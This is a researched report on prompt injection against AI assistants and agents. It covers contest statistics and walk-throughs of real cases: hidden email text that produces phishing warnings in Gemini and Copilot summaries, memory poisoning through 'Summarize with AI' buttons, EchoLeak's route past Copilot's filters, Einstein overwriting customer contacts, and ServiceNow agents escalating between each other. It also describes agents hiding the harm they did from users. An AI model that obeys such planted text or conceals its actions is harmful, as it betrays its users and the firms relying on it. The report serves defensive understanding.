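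In each scenario, the agent was partway through an ordinary job, such as managing email, reviewing code or using a booking website. Participants could write only text that an outsider might control, such as the body of an email or a product review. The agent then took its next turn, making as many tool calls as it needed. Agents that called tools for jobs such as shopping or finance were the most vulnerable, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for those operating a screen and 2.5% for those writing code.

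To succeed, an attack generally had to do harm and hide it. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. A language model then scored the agent's reply for concealment, meaning that the reply showed the user no sign of the attack. If the agent mentioned the suspicious text or asked for confirmation, the attack failed. Some scenarios also required the agent to give the user a false explanation. In seven of the 41 scenarios, only the program's check counted, so a recorded success did not require concealment.

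In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a message about a critical contract deadline and a marketing email written by an attacker. The text in the marketing email leads the assistant to mark the deadline message as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary of the other messages is plausible and contains no false statements, so checking it against those messages would reveal no error. The user would have to notice that the deadline message was missing, which is harder because it no longer appears as unread.

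Because of the concealment rule, the headline rates understate how often agents took a harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took one in about 16% of attempts, and its reply also passed scoring in about 53% of those, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. For Opus 4.5, the reply passed in only 23.7% of such cases, so its headline rate of 0.5% implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. In most of those cases, the reply contained some clue for the user.

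Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on the vulnerability of agents that face a single attempt in a single turn. Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote the attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, down to details such as the identifier of the email to hide. A real outsider would have to discover or guess this information. The organisers had also asked developers to switch off the separate filters that many products use to screen text.

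But a skilled attacker could succeed more often than these figures show, because they average over everyone's attempts, including beginners'. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. When the researchers tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, the success rate was 2.5% against Opus 4.5 and 53% against the weakest model, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. The contest also excluded attacks that unfold over several exchanges.

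Anthropic, the developer of Claude, proposed the contest, and one of its models had the lowest attack success rate. But participants saw only random aliases for the models, and the researchers found no clear link between a model's rate and the number of people who attacked it. A model's resistance seemed to depend more on its developer's training methods than on its general ability. Success rates correlated only weakly with scores on a test of scientific knowledge, and the correlation was not statistically significant.

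### What half a per cent means under repetition

Even a 0.5% success rate can be enough for an attacker, because sending another email takes almost no money or effort. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5%, that is about 39% for 100 attempts and 99% for 1,000.

Real attempts are not independent, mainly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, describes an automated attacker that made 200 attempts at each of 14 tasks on a graphical interface. With the model's extended reasoning on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same task. With the same independent chance of success on every attempt, the attacker would have broken about nine of the 14 tasks. In the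 one task it did break, 7.5% of attempts succeeded, so it would need only about nine attempts there for an even chance of success.

The success rate therefore tends to level off as attempts accumulate. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, very strong attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, where the rate rose from 17.8% on one attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With independent attempts, it would have passed 99% after about 24.

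Attempts can also depend on each other in ways that help the attacker. A person who sees why one version failed can write a better one, as happened with the rewritten emails against Sonnet 4.6. Attackers can reuse what works. In the contest, one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. A text that works on one firm's assistant may therefore work on many others. But each extra attempt gives the target another chance to notice and block the sender.

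### Success rates in 2026

The contest's models date from 2025, and the best ones have improved since. Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and several developers have built a follow-up benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts:

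| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 43.9% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran this comparison, which is a reason for some caution about its models' lead. It tested its own models without extra safeguards, while the rival products may have had some, which if anything favours the rivals. But Gray Swan had given each developer the attacks used on that developer's models in the earlier contest, to help with research on resistance. A low score on similar attacks could partly reflect familiarity with the earlier ones, the weakness Ye and colleagues warn about.

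Attack success rates also depend heavily on where the assistant works. When professional testers attacked agents using a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5, both with extended reasoning on. Mythos 5, which had done nearly as well as Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, failed 29.7% of the time. VentureBeat notes that other developers don't break their results down this way, which makes comparisons difficult. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 does distinguish how an attack arrives, with low failure rates for attacks through the chat and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

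No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that the problem may never be fully solved. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is a very good result, but it is statistically compatible with a weakness in up to about 2% of similar scenarios. One of the safeguards blocks dangerous actions before the agent takes them, but an attack that only changes the wording of a summary involves no such action.

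Success rates for altered summaries are harder to find. The contest mostly required a harmful action, and only two of its 41 scenarios were judged on the agent's reply alone. The follow-up benchmark also focuses on irreversible actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files and making unintended payments. A firm whose assistant can only write text avoids many of those dangers, but it can't learn from these figures how often an outsider could get the assistant to leave an email out of a summary.

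## How do attackers mislead people through summaries and recommendations?

Some attackers only need the assistant to write text. They get it to repeat a warning, praise a product or move an application up a list, then rely on a person with the right password or spending authority to act on the result.

### A false warning in a Gmail summary

Gemini for Workspace, Google's assistant for office users, can summarise an email in Gmail on request. In July 2025 Mozilla's 0DIN, a programme through which researchers report flaws in AI systems, published a way to put a stranger's message into those summaries. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes the demonstration by an unnamed researcher.

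The attacker controlled only the body of one email. It was mostly ordinary prose, but it also contained an instruction to Gemini in white or zero-size letters, which Gmail displayed as blank space. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a warning that the recipient's Gmail password was no longer safe, along with a phone number to call. Anyone who called would have reached the attacker, who could then ask for the password. The email contained no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect.

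Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate because spammers could send such emails in bulk, but each recipient still had to ask for a summary and act on it. *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini’s Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) reports that none of Google, the researcher or 0DIN had seen a verified case of anyone using the trick on real Gemini users.

Google said it was constantly training its models to resist such attacks, SC Media reports. It also said it had updated the models to recognise these instructions and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). The original demonstration used a phone number, so blocking links would not have stopped it. It would have helped against a variant in Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI*, whose writer got Gemini to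 include links to live phishing sites.

The security firm HiddenLayer had earlier described phishing through Gemini in Gmail, and reported that Google regarded some of the outputs as "Intended Behaviors". Google has since changed its position. It now says in its help pages that if one of a set of emails contains malicious content, Gemini may decline to summarise the set, or may leave out the malicious part and summarise the rest. In the second case, Google tells administrators, the user sees a notice that Gemini has excluded some content for security reasons. The notice at least lets the user know that something is missing, whereas the summary in Gray Swan's contest omitted an email about a deadline without any notice.

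Figueroa had advised firms to teach staff that a Gemini summary is never an authoritative security alert, but Gemini now issues these real security notices, so staff can't dismiss every notice as fake. They can still check whether a notice includes a request. Google's published wording includes none, whereas the false warning included a request for a phone call. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's AI security team that indirect prompt injection isn't a problem that one solves and moves on from.

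### The same trick in Copilot and ChatGPT

The security company Permiso tried a similar attack on Microsoft Copilot and found that the result depended on which Copilot interface the user chose. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* compares three ways of summarising the same email: a button in Outlook, a chat pane beside the message, and Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program. When the planted instruction was short and obvious, Copilot flagged it and refused to summarise the email. The researchers then surrounded the instruction with more ordinary business prose. The Outlook button sometimes gave a normal summary and sometimes let fragments of the instruction through, while the chat pane usually ignored the instruction. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's words to the end of a normal summary.

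Permiso then used the method to add a security alert with a link. An employee has little reason to suspect that Copilot is safer in one window than in another, and would probably use whichever one gave an answer. Permiso's tests show that the attack could work, but not how often, because it doesn't report how many attempts it made.

Microsoft reproduced the problem five days after Permiso reported it in January 2026, and finished distributing a fix on 11 March. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026), an entry in a catalogue of software flaws, rates its severity 7.1 out of 10 and lists it as not exploited. The official description is about information disclosure because Permiso also found that the planted text could pull recent Teams messages into the attacker's link.

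Permiso next tested web pages instead of emails. In the tests described in *ChatGPhish*, published on 29 May 2026, the attacker controlled some of the text on a page that the user chose to visit. One page was the introduction to a software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and another was a page the researchers built. The user opened the page in the Firefox browser and asked ChatGPT to summarise it. ChatGPT wrote a genuine summary, followed by a notice that someone had added a new device to the user's account and a link to click.

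The attack relied on two separate weaknesses. The model followed the planted instruction, and ChatGPT's website then displayed the outsider's link as a working link without labelling its source. The website also loaded pictures from addresses the outsider had chosen, which Permiso used to place a QR code in the answer. A user who scanned it with a phone would open a web address that had never appeared on the computer, where the firm's link checks might have caught it. Loading the picture also revealed the user's internet address, browser type and the time ChatGPT answered, even if the user ignored the picture. An attacker could use that to learn that a particular target had just read the page, and then phone them.

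OpenAI responded less readily than Microsoft had. It first marked Permiso's report as impossible to reproduce. After Permiso sent a fuller version, OpenAI classed it as not applicable and later as a duplicate of someone else's report, which suggests that OpenAI already knew about at least part of the problem. Permiso asked OpenAI to consider the wider effects and published three weeks later. Permiso's timeline lists no fix.

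A false summary can also persuade someone to give software more access. The Hacker News (2026) describes a flaw called WebPromptTrap in BrowserOS, a web browser with a built-in agent. Hidden instructions in an ordinary-looking article produced a summary that led the user to approve an authorisation step. The developers have since fixed the flaw.

### Why a warning sounds more credible from an assistant

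If an email from an office chair supplier contained the sentence "Your Gmail password has been stolen," the reader would wonder how the supplier could know that. If the same sentence came at the end of Gemini's summary of the email, the reader would hardly question it, because Google makes Gemini and runs Gmail, and one might expect such a warning from Google.

The summary also removes the clues that people have learned to look for in a suspicious email, such as a strange sender address or a clumsy layout, and presents the content in the assistant's own formatting and tone. TechRepublic's *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* quotes Andi Ahmeti, the Permiso researcher credited with finding the Copilot flaw, as saying that users have spent years learning to distrust emails but "that skepticism does not transfer to AI-generated summaries".

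Two other things may help the attacker. The reader asked for the summary and is already reading it, so the attacker doesn't have to attract their attention, as a phishing email does. The rest of the summary is also usually correct, so a reader who knows something about the subject sees evidence that the assistant is working properly.

Reading the original email may help less than reading the reviews did in the online shopping experiment, because the instruction appears in the email only as blank space. A reader who believes the warning came from Google has no reason to look for it in the supplier's email, and may not be suspicious when it isn't there.

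These are reasons to expect people to believe the warning, but neither 0DIN nor Permiso tested it on ordinary users. Some readers would surely find it odd that a summary about chair deliveries ended with a password alert. Others might call their own IT department instead of the number given. A demonstration with screenshots can't establish how often readers would notice, which would take experiments with people.

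### Memory poisoning through "Summarize with AI" buttons

Memory poisoning plants an entry in the memory an assistant keeps between conversations, so it can still influence answers weeks later, whereas a false warning has to work while the user is looking at it.

Microsoft security researchers reported in February 2026 that ordinary companies were promoting themselves through "Summarize with AI" buttons next to articles on their websites. Each button is a link that opens the reader's own assistant with a request written by the company, which the assistant then carries out. The request tells the assistant to summarize the article and then to remember the company as a trusted source. The reader sees a useful summary. If the attempt works, the assistant also saves a note about the company and later treats it as the reader's own preference.

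Unlike instructions hidden in an email or a web page, the company's words arrive in the user's message. A model could therefore obey them even if it tracked role labels perfectly.

Over 60 days, the researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct requests of this kind from 31 companies. All were real businesses rather than criminal gangs, and they worked in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services. One sold security products. Some requests tried to store a complete sales pitch, with product features. A company doesn't need any technical skill to do this because free software produces the buttons. The software's promoters advertise it as a way to gain a "presence in AI memory".

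Microsoft illustrates the danger with an imaginary chief financial officer who clicks such a button and, weeks later, asks the assistant to compare suppliers of cloud computing. The assistant strongly recommends the company behind the button, and the officer's firm signs a contract worth millions. The study includes no real case like this. It counted different requests, which does not show how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether anyone bought anything as a result. Microsoft acknowledges that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some previously reported behaviours in Copilot no longer worked.

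The count could also be too low, because the researchers looked at links in emails and readers would come across many of these buttons on websites. The study is good evidence that dozens of firms have tried the method, but weak evidence of how much it has distorted purchasing.

A company that plants a note of this kind to get more recommendations could also make it easier for others to mislead its readers. Many of the websites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a site might also trust a stranger's comment there.

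Users can read the assistant's stored memories in its settings and delete any they don't recognise. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. This is a weaker check, because the same assistant writes the explanation and may give sensible reasons without mentioning the stored note. References are more useful if the user opens them and they come from someone other than the recommended company.

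### Hidden text in job applications and manuscripts

A firm may use an assistant to score or shortlist job applications before a recruiter reads any. The applicant controls the CV that the assistant processes, and the recruiter sees the names that the assistant ranked highest. Long before language models, applicants hid keywords in white text to get past simpler filters. With a language model, they can try hiding an instruction to rate the application highly.

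Suppose 200 people apply and the recruiter reads only the ten applications that the assistant ranks highest. If an unsuitable applicant uses a trick to get into the top ten, the recruiter can still notice the weak CV and reject it, but will never read the application that was pushed down to eleventh place. Reading the shortlist carefully therefore doesn't help the honest applicant who lost a place. If the recruiter also relies on the assistant's summary of each CV, they are less likely to notice the weak one.

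Academic authors have also used hidden instructions to try to influence peer review, in which other researchers judge a manuscript before a journal or conference accepts it. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that 17 preprints, which are papers that authors post online before formal publication, contained hidden instructions for AI systems to review them favourably. Their lead authors came from 14 institutions. Nikkei's finding does not show whether the instructions changed any reviewer's verdict.

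One author defended the practice as a countermeasure against lazy reviewers who let AI do their work. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a leading conference, declared that a hidden request for a good review is scientific misconduct, even though its own rules forbade reviewers to have AI write their reviews. It compared the request to a bribe, which an author shouldn't offer even if the reviewer isn't allowed to accept it. ICML did, however, accept hidden text that only detects whether a reviewer has used AI. Nikkei noted that Elsevier banned AI tools from peer review at the time, while Springer Nature allowed them for parts of the process.

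ICML's distinction is a fairly good answer to the author's defence. An author could expose a lazy reviewer by inserting text that makes an AI-written review contain some harmless, unusual phrase. An instruction to praise the paper, if it works, gets the author a better review without exposing anyone.

### Where self-promotion becomes manipulation

Applicants, authors and companies all have a right to present themselves well, and a good deal of what they write is now read first by software. They can reasonably write with that software in mind. The difficulty is to say when they have gone too far. A job application could contain any of the following:

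| Text in the application | Visible to the recruiter? | What the screening assistant receives |
|---|---|---|
| A true statement that the applicant managed 12 people | Yes | A fact |
| The job advertisement's own term for a skill the applicant has | Yes | A fact that is easier to match |
| The same skill repeated 30 times in white text | No | A true fact with false emphasis |
| A skill the applicant lacks, in white text | No | A lie |
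| A hidden request for the highest score | No | An instruction |

The first two are ordinary self-promotion and the last two are clearly manipulation. The third is harder to classify because the applicant hasn't lied. But the applicant expects the repetition to affect the assistant and has hidden it from the recruiter in white text. A recruiter who saw it would probably count it against the applicant.

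That suggests testing whether the text would still work if its author told the reader about it. A job applicant could admit to using the advertisement's vocabulary. A company would have more trouble getting readers to click a button labelled "Summarise this article and recommend us from now on". The actual label promises only a summary. The request to recommend the company appears in the assistant's input box after the reader clicks, so the company might argue that it isn't strictly secret, but the assistant starts work on it at once.

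It isn't enough for a recommendation to be true. A company that asks an assistant to remember it as a trusted source may well be trustworthy, but the reader would object just as much as if it weren't, because the company decided for the reader whom to trust.

Website owners have long tried to rank higher in search results, and search companies tolerate clear page titles but punish hidden keywords. Microsoft compares the memory buttons with manipulated search results and with adware, software that puts unwanted advertisements on someone's computer. Adware seems the closer comparison because a planted memory affects one person's assistant rather than a public list that anyone can inspect. That person's colleagues may get a different answer to the same question.

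### Sellers who steer someone else's assistant

A seller can also influence a recommendation without touching the assistant's memory. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this on proactive agents, which use what they know about the user to make suggestions without being asked. Earlier studies had shown that text on a seller's web page could change how a model ranked products. This study also measured whether users followed the recommendation.

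In each task, an agent running on GPT-5 could recommend one of three options, such as travel or software products. The seller of one option could add text for the agent to read alongside its own product. The seller couldn't see the user's information, change the facts about any product or give the agent new permissions. It used the added text to tell the agent to focus on its product, connect that product with whatever the user needed, and offer help with next steps, such as preparing a checklist.

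A seller can use general directions to get an AI agent to write a personal sales pitch for each user, drawing on private information that the seller doesn't have. That information never reaches the seller, so a firm that checks only for leaks would miss the problem.

Six language models played the user, and each completed 144 trials with neutral text and 144 with the steering text in each of three software environments. The environments differ in how they give the agent information about the user. In PARE the agent can look at the user's notes, TGL controls whether and when the agent speaks up, and ProPerSim supplies remembered details automatically.

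| Environment | Simulated users who chose the seller's product, neutral text | With steering text |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

Connecting the product with the user's needs persuaded the simulated users most. With GPT-5 as the user in PARE, text that only told the agent to concentrate on the product raised the share of trials in which the user chose it from 11.8% to 43.8%. Also telling the agent to connect the product with the user's needs raised that share to 79.9%. When the researchers added offers of help instead, the agent recommended the product in 97.9% of trials, but the user chose it in only 34.0%.

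Lengthening a pitch made much less difference than matching the product to the user's needs. When simulated users saw 43 recommendations again in several versions, they accepted the basic version 55.8% of the time and one about twice as long 60.5% of the time. They accepted a shorter version that correctly matched the product to their needs 90.7% of the time. They rejected every version that described the wrong configuration, so they were paying some attention to the facts.

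The 77-point increase in PARE overstates how many customers the steering took from other sellers. With neutral text, PARE's agent almost never used the user's notes, so its recommendations were generic and the simulated users often chose nothing. When GPT-5 simulated the user, it chose a product in only 36% of neutral trials, compared with 90% of steered ones. About 23 points of the seller's gain came from rival products, and about 53 came from users who would otherwise have chosen nothing.

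ProPerSim is probably a better guide to a good commercial assistant, because its agent already used the customer's details without being told to. There, again with GPT-5 as the user, a few lines of text still raised the seller's share of all purchases from 51% to 81%. In every environment, some simulated users chose the seller's product even when it was worse than its rivals in quality and price, although a better product always did better.

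In 25 tasks, such as persuading someone to take on an unpaid duty, the researchers also let the conversation continue for up to five exchanges. The agent then gave real support to the outsider's aim in 92% of conversations, up from 32%. The simulated user fully approved in six tasks, up from two, but that difference is too small to rule out chance.

In PARE, the results for the agent's own behaviour come directly from what it wrote and don't depend on the simulated users. GPT-5 recommended the seller's product in 42.9% of neutral trials and 99.8% of steered ones. The simulated users add some evidence that the pitch would satisfy a reader who checks it against a list of requirements, but they can't show what share of real people would agree. A real person can ask a colleague, look at another website, worry about the budget or not read the recommendation. Six language models that respond in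 the same direction are also much less informative than six separate groups of people, because the models have learned from similar text. Wang and colleagues say that their percentages don't estimate how real users behave.

They also did not try to get past defences, and GPT-5 was more than a year old when the study appeared. Models better at ignoring instructions in outside material would presumably recommend the seller's product less often.

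### Misleading an assistant without an instruction

Attackers can also mislead software without giving it instructions. The Hacker News reports that phishing emails have carried hidden passages from a genuine newsletter or a romance novel, so that an AI-based email filter would classify the whole message as harmless.

A slanted document can mislead people through a summary without any hidden text. Suppose a software supplier writes an 8,000-word report on its accounting system and devotes 80 words, or 1%, to the fact that the system can't import old records. A purchasing manager asks an assistant for a 150-word summary. A proportional summary would give the limitation one and a half words, so the assistant will probably leave it out. The manager then won't learn the one fact that should have ruled out the purchase, even if every sentence in the summary is accurate.

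The supplier can plan for this by putting its strongest claims in the headings and opening paragraphs, and by comparing its product with rivals only on points where it wins. It can also publish the same claims under several names, so that an assistant searching the web finds what look like several sources in agreement. Models tend to overgeneralise, which may help the supplier a little more, for example by turning "customers saved up to 30%" into "customers save 30%".

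Most buyers know to discount the claims in a seller's one-sided brochure, because the logo, glossy photographs and enthusiastic tone remind them who wrote it. An assistant's neutral-sounding summary removes those reminders, much as Gemini's summary removed the signs of a phishing email.

Writing "the supplier claims" before each claim would remind the manager where the claims come from, but it wouldn't reveal what the supplier left out. A manager who compares the summary with the report will find that they agree, because the supplier made all the misleading choices in the report. The manager can ask the assistant about limitations, which should bring up the 80 words on old records. If the supplier hasn't mentioned the problem anywhere, the manager will have to learn about it from someone else, such as a firm that already uses the system.

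## How do attackers misuse the access an assistant has been given?

Many assistants can open files, send messages or edit records as well as write summaries. An attacker who steers one of them may not have to persuade anyone, whereas an attacker who plants a false sentence in a summary still needs someone to believe it.

### Whose rights does the assistant use?

An office assistant usually has the same access rights as the employee using it. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, can search a clerk's mailbox and any shared folder the clerk can open, but it can't open the payroll folder if the clerk can't. Without this rule, junior staff could use the assistant to read files that the firm had barred them from opening.

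Limiting an assistant to its user's permissions gives no protection when an outsider's email is steering the assistant. If the email tells a clerk's assistant to open a contract, the system checks whether the clerk may read it, but not who wanted it opened. The clerk may read it, so the system opens the file. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its access for someone who lacks that access.

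An attacker working through an employee's assistant can reach only what that employee can, so an attack through a clerk's assistant can do less harm than one through a finance director's. But the attacker doesn't have to know in advance whose assistant will read the text. An instruction can stay in a shared mailbox for weeks, and the possible damage depends on the access rights of the person whose assistant eventually reads it.

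Some agents, particularly those that talk to customers, have their own access rights instead. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* reports that the security firm Zenity found over 3,000 internet-facing agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Zenity showed how an outsider could use such an agent to obtain a company's entire customer database. Microsoft has patched that weakness. These agents can reach whatever their builders gave them access to, which may be far more than any single customer conversation requires.

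### EchoLeak: from an outside email to an internal secret

In January 2025 the security start-up Aim Security told Microsoft that a single email could make Copilot leak a firm's internal data. Its researchers had spent about three months working out how Copilot operated. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the information moved:

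1. The attacker sends an employee an email. Its instructions read like an ordinary business request to the employee and never mention AI, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions lets it through.
2. Some time later, the employee asks Copilot a routine question, perhaps about parental leave. Copilot searches the employee's email, files and chats for relevant material and finds the attacker's email among the results.
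3. The model now has the question, the firm's documents and the attacker's email in the same input. Following the email, it picks out the most sensitive information it can see and writes it into the web address of a picture in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the picture. To do so it has to request that address, so the secret travels with the request and ends up in the log of the attacker's server.

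The attacker couldn't know what the employee would ask, so the researchers divided the email into sections with headings on common office subjects, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions under each. Copilot then retrieved the email when asked about various topics. Ravia doesn't report how often the whole attack worked.

Microsoft also had two defenses to stop Copilot's answers from leaking data. Copilot removed links to outside websites from its answers, but the filter missed links written in a less common format. The web page that displayed the answers loaded pictures only from approved addresses. However, one of those addresses belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and the secret left through that service.

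The employee would have seen an answer and perhaps a broken picture. The email also included an instruction not to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot didn't list it as a source. An employee who noticed the picture would have had little reason to connect it with an email from a stranger.

Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the employee doesn't have to click on anything. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot scanning email in the background, but in Ravia's account the attack starts only when the employee asks Copilot a question. That requirement barely hinders the attack in a firm where people use Copilot every day.

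*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that Copilot couldn't send email by itself. Data could still get out because the software that displayed its answers could contact outside servers. A firm could reasonably have overlooked this and thought of Copilot as an assistant that only read documents and answered questions. The programmer Willison (2025) describes a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text and some way to send data out. Firms may overlook the last of these when the data leaves through a picture instead of an obvious send function.

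### Microsoft's fix and its statement about customers

Microsoft first attempted a fix in April 2025, found related problems in May and completed the repair that month. It made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft began stripping certain links and embedded pictures from outside content, and offered options to restrict Copilot's use of outside messages.

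Aim waited until 11 June to publish its findings. According to GCVE (2025), a public database of software flaws, Microsoft rated the severity of the flaw, CVE-2025-32711, at 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that five months was on the "(very) high side" for a repair. He said it took that long partly because the problem was new and it took time to involve the right teams at Microsoft.

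Microsoft said that Aim had reported the problem "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Cybersecurity Dive reports that Gruss also saw no evidence that attackers had targeted customers, although his company sold protection against such attacks and might have gained from finding a victim. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its entry of 14 June.

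Microsoft runs the service and was in the best position to look for traces, so its statement deserves some weight. But the company didn't say how it had checked, and an attack that employees can't notice would produce few complaints. Outsiders can't verify the claim, though nothing in the published record contradicts it.

Copilot ran on GPT-4 at the time, and the best models of 2026 are much better at resisting planted instructions. Still, data leaks through Copilot have continued to turn up. In the SearchLeak attack, described by the Cloud Security Alliance, an employee clicked a link that passed the attacker's request to Copilot's search page. The request arrived as if the employee had typed it, like those behind the "Summarize with AI" buttons. Copilot could then leak emails, security codes and other material from the employee's mailbox, calendar and files. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824*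 lists the flaw as fully mitigated.

### A support request that rewrites customer records

An outsider can also use an assistant to change data. Salesforce sells software for storing customer records, and its assistant, Einstein, answers employees' questions about those records. Many firms let the public contact them through a web form or a support email address. Salesforce can turn each message into a "case" in the firm's records, so a stranger can write to a database that employees regard as their own.

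Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* shows how an instruction in such a case can reach Einstein's language model. As an unusual precaution, Salesforce had the software display the results of Einstein's record lookups without first giving them to the model, so an instruction in a record should have had no effect. But the results stayed in the conversation, and the model read them if the employee asked a follow-up question.

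Einstein read only the subject lines of cases, and each subject line could hold just 255 characters, so the attacker used four cases to submit instructions for what Einstein should do if anyone asked about the first one. An employee then asked for the open cases. Einstein displayed only the first three records, and the attacker's were further down, where Einstein could read them but the employee couldn't.

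The employee then asked what the first case was about. Instead of answering, Einstein looked up the firm's customer contacts and replaced their email addresses with the attacker's. Einstein had overwritten the records before the employee could see that anything was wrong. SecurityWeek notes that an attacker could use this to route a firm's correspondence with customers through a server the attacker controls.

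The attack worked only if an administrator at the firm had chosen to give Einstein the ability to edit contacts, which took two clicks. An administrator might well do this so that staff could update a phone number by asking Einstein, without considering that a member of the public could then cause an update too.

Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the specific issue on 11 July 2025 and that it was no longer exploitable. Zenity wrote in an undated post that the attack still worked and that Salesforce had given no date for a fix. The two accounts can both be true if Zenity wrote its post before the fix.

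On 28 July 2025, Noma Security reported a flaw called ForcedLeak in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents (The Hacker News, 2025). An outsider could again exploit a public form, this time one for sales enquiries, to expose customer data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that Salesforce responded by limiting Agentforce to trusted web addresses and securing an expired address that attackers could have taken over.

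Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) describes another Agentforce attack, in which text in a public sales form led the agent to send customer data out by email. Researchers found a similar weakness in a Microsoft form connected to Copilot. Both companies issued patches that closed these particular routes, but the forms still have to accept text from strangers.

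### When one agent asks a more powerful one for help

A firm may try to limit the danger by giving each agent only a few tools. For example, an agent that reads support tickets might be unable to edit them. This offers less protection if the agent can get another agent to edit them.

Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni tested this kind of misuse on ServiceNow, whose software many firms use for IT support. ServiceNow's AI agents can find one another and share work. Costello created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket whose description told any agent reading it to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into the new one, and to find another agent if it couldn't do this alone.

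An administrator then used an agent that categorised and summarised tickets. That agent couldn't edit records, so ServiceNow's software found one that could. The second agent read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket. The attacker could read them there because people can open tickets they have filed.

Both agents worked with the administrator's rights, not those of the person who wrote the ticket, because the administrator had started the task. The second agent also received the request from another of the firm's agents, much as the manager in the supplier example received a form from the clerk. Neither handoff included a check of who had originally wanted the work done.

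In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user administrator rights and to email the contents of records outside the firm. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The attacks worked only where agents could use their tools without asking a person first.

ServiceNow agents published to the same channel joined the same team by default, often without the administrator realising it. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. It did not issue a patch, so customers have to change the settings themselves.

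Costello's attacker already had an account, but AppOmni warns that any agent is at risk if it reads text written by someone other than the person using it. A firm that turns customers' emails into tickets could therefore give an outsider the same opportunity.

### Drafts that leave under an employee's name

An assistant that writes drafts can carry an attacker's words to people the attacker couldn't easily reach. Suppose a customer emails the accounts department to ask about an invoice, and a clerk has the assistant draft a reply. Hidden instructions in another email in the mailbox cause the assistant to add a line saying the firm has a new bank account. The clerk fixes the greeting, misses the line and sends the reply.

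The customer receives an email that answers their own question, comes from the usual address of a clerk they know, and passes the mail system's checks. They decide whether to trust the email by whether they trust the clerk. The clerk is trustworthy, but the account number came from someone the customer has never heard of.

A phone call to the clerk might expose the fraud, but a busy clerk could also confirm the number by reading it from the sent message or by asking the assistant, which may still be following the attacker's instructions.

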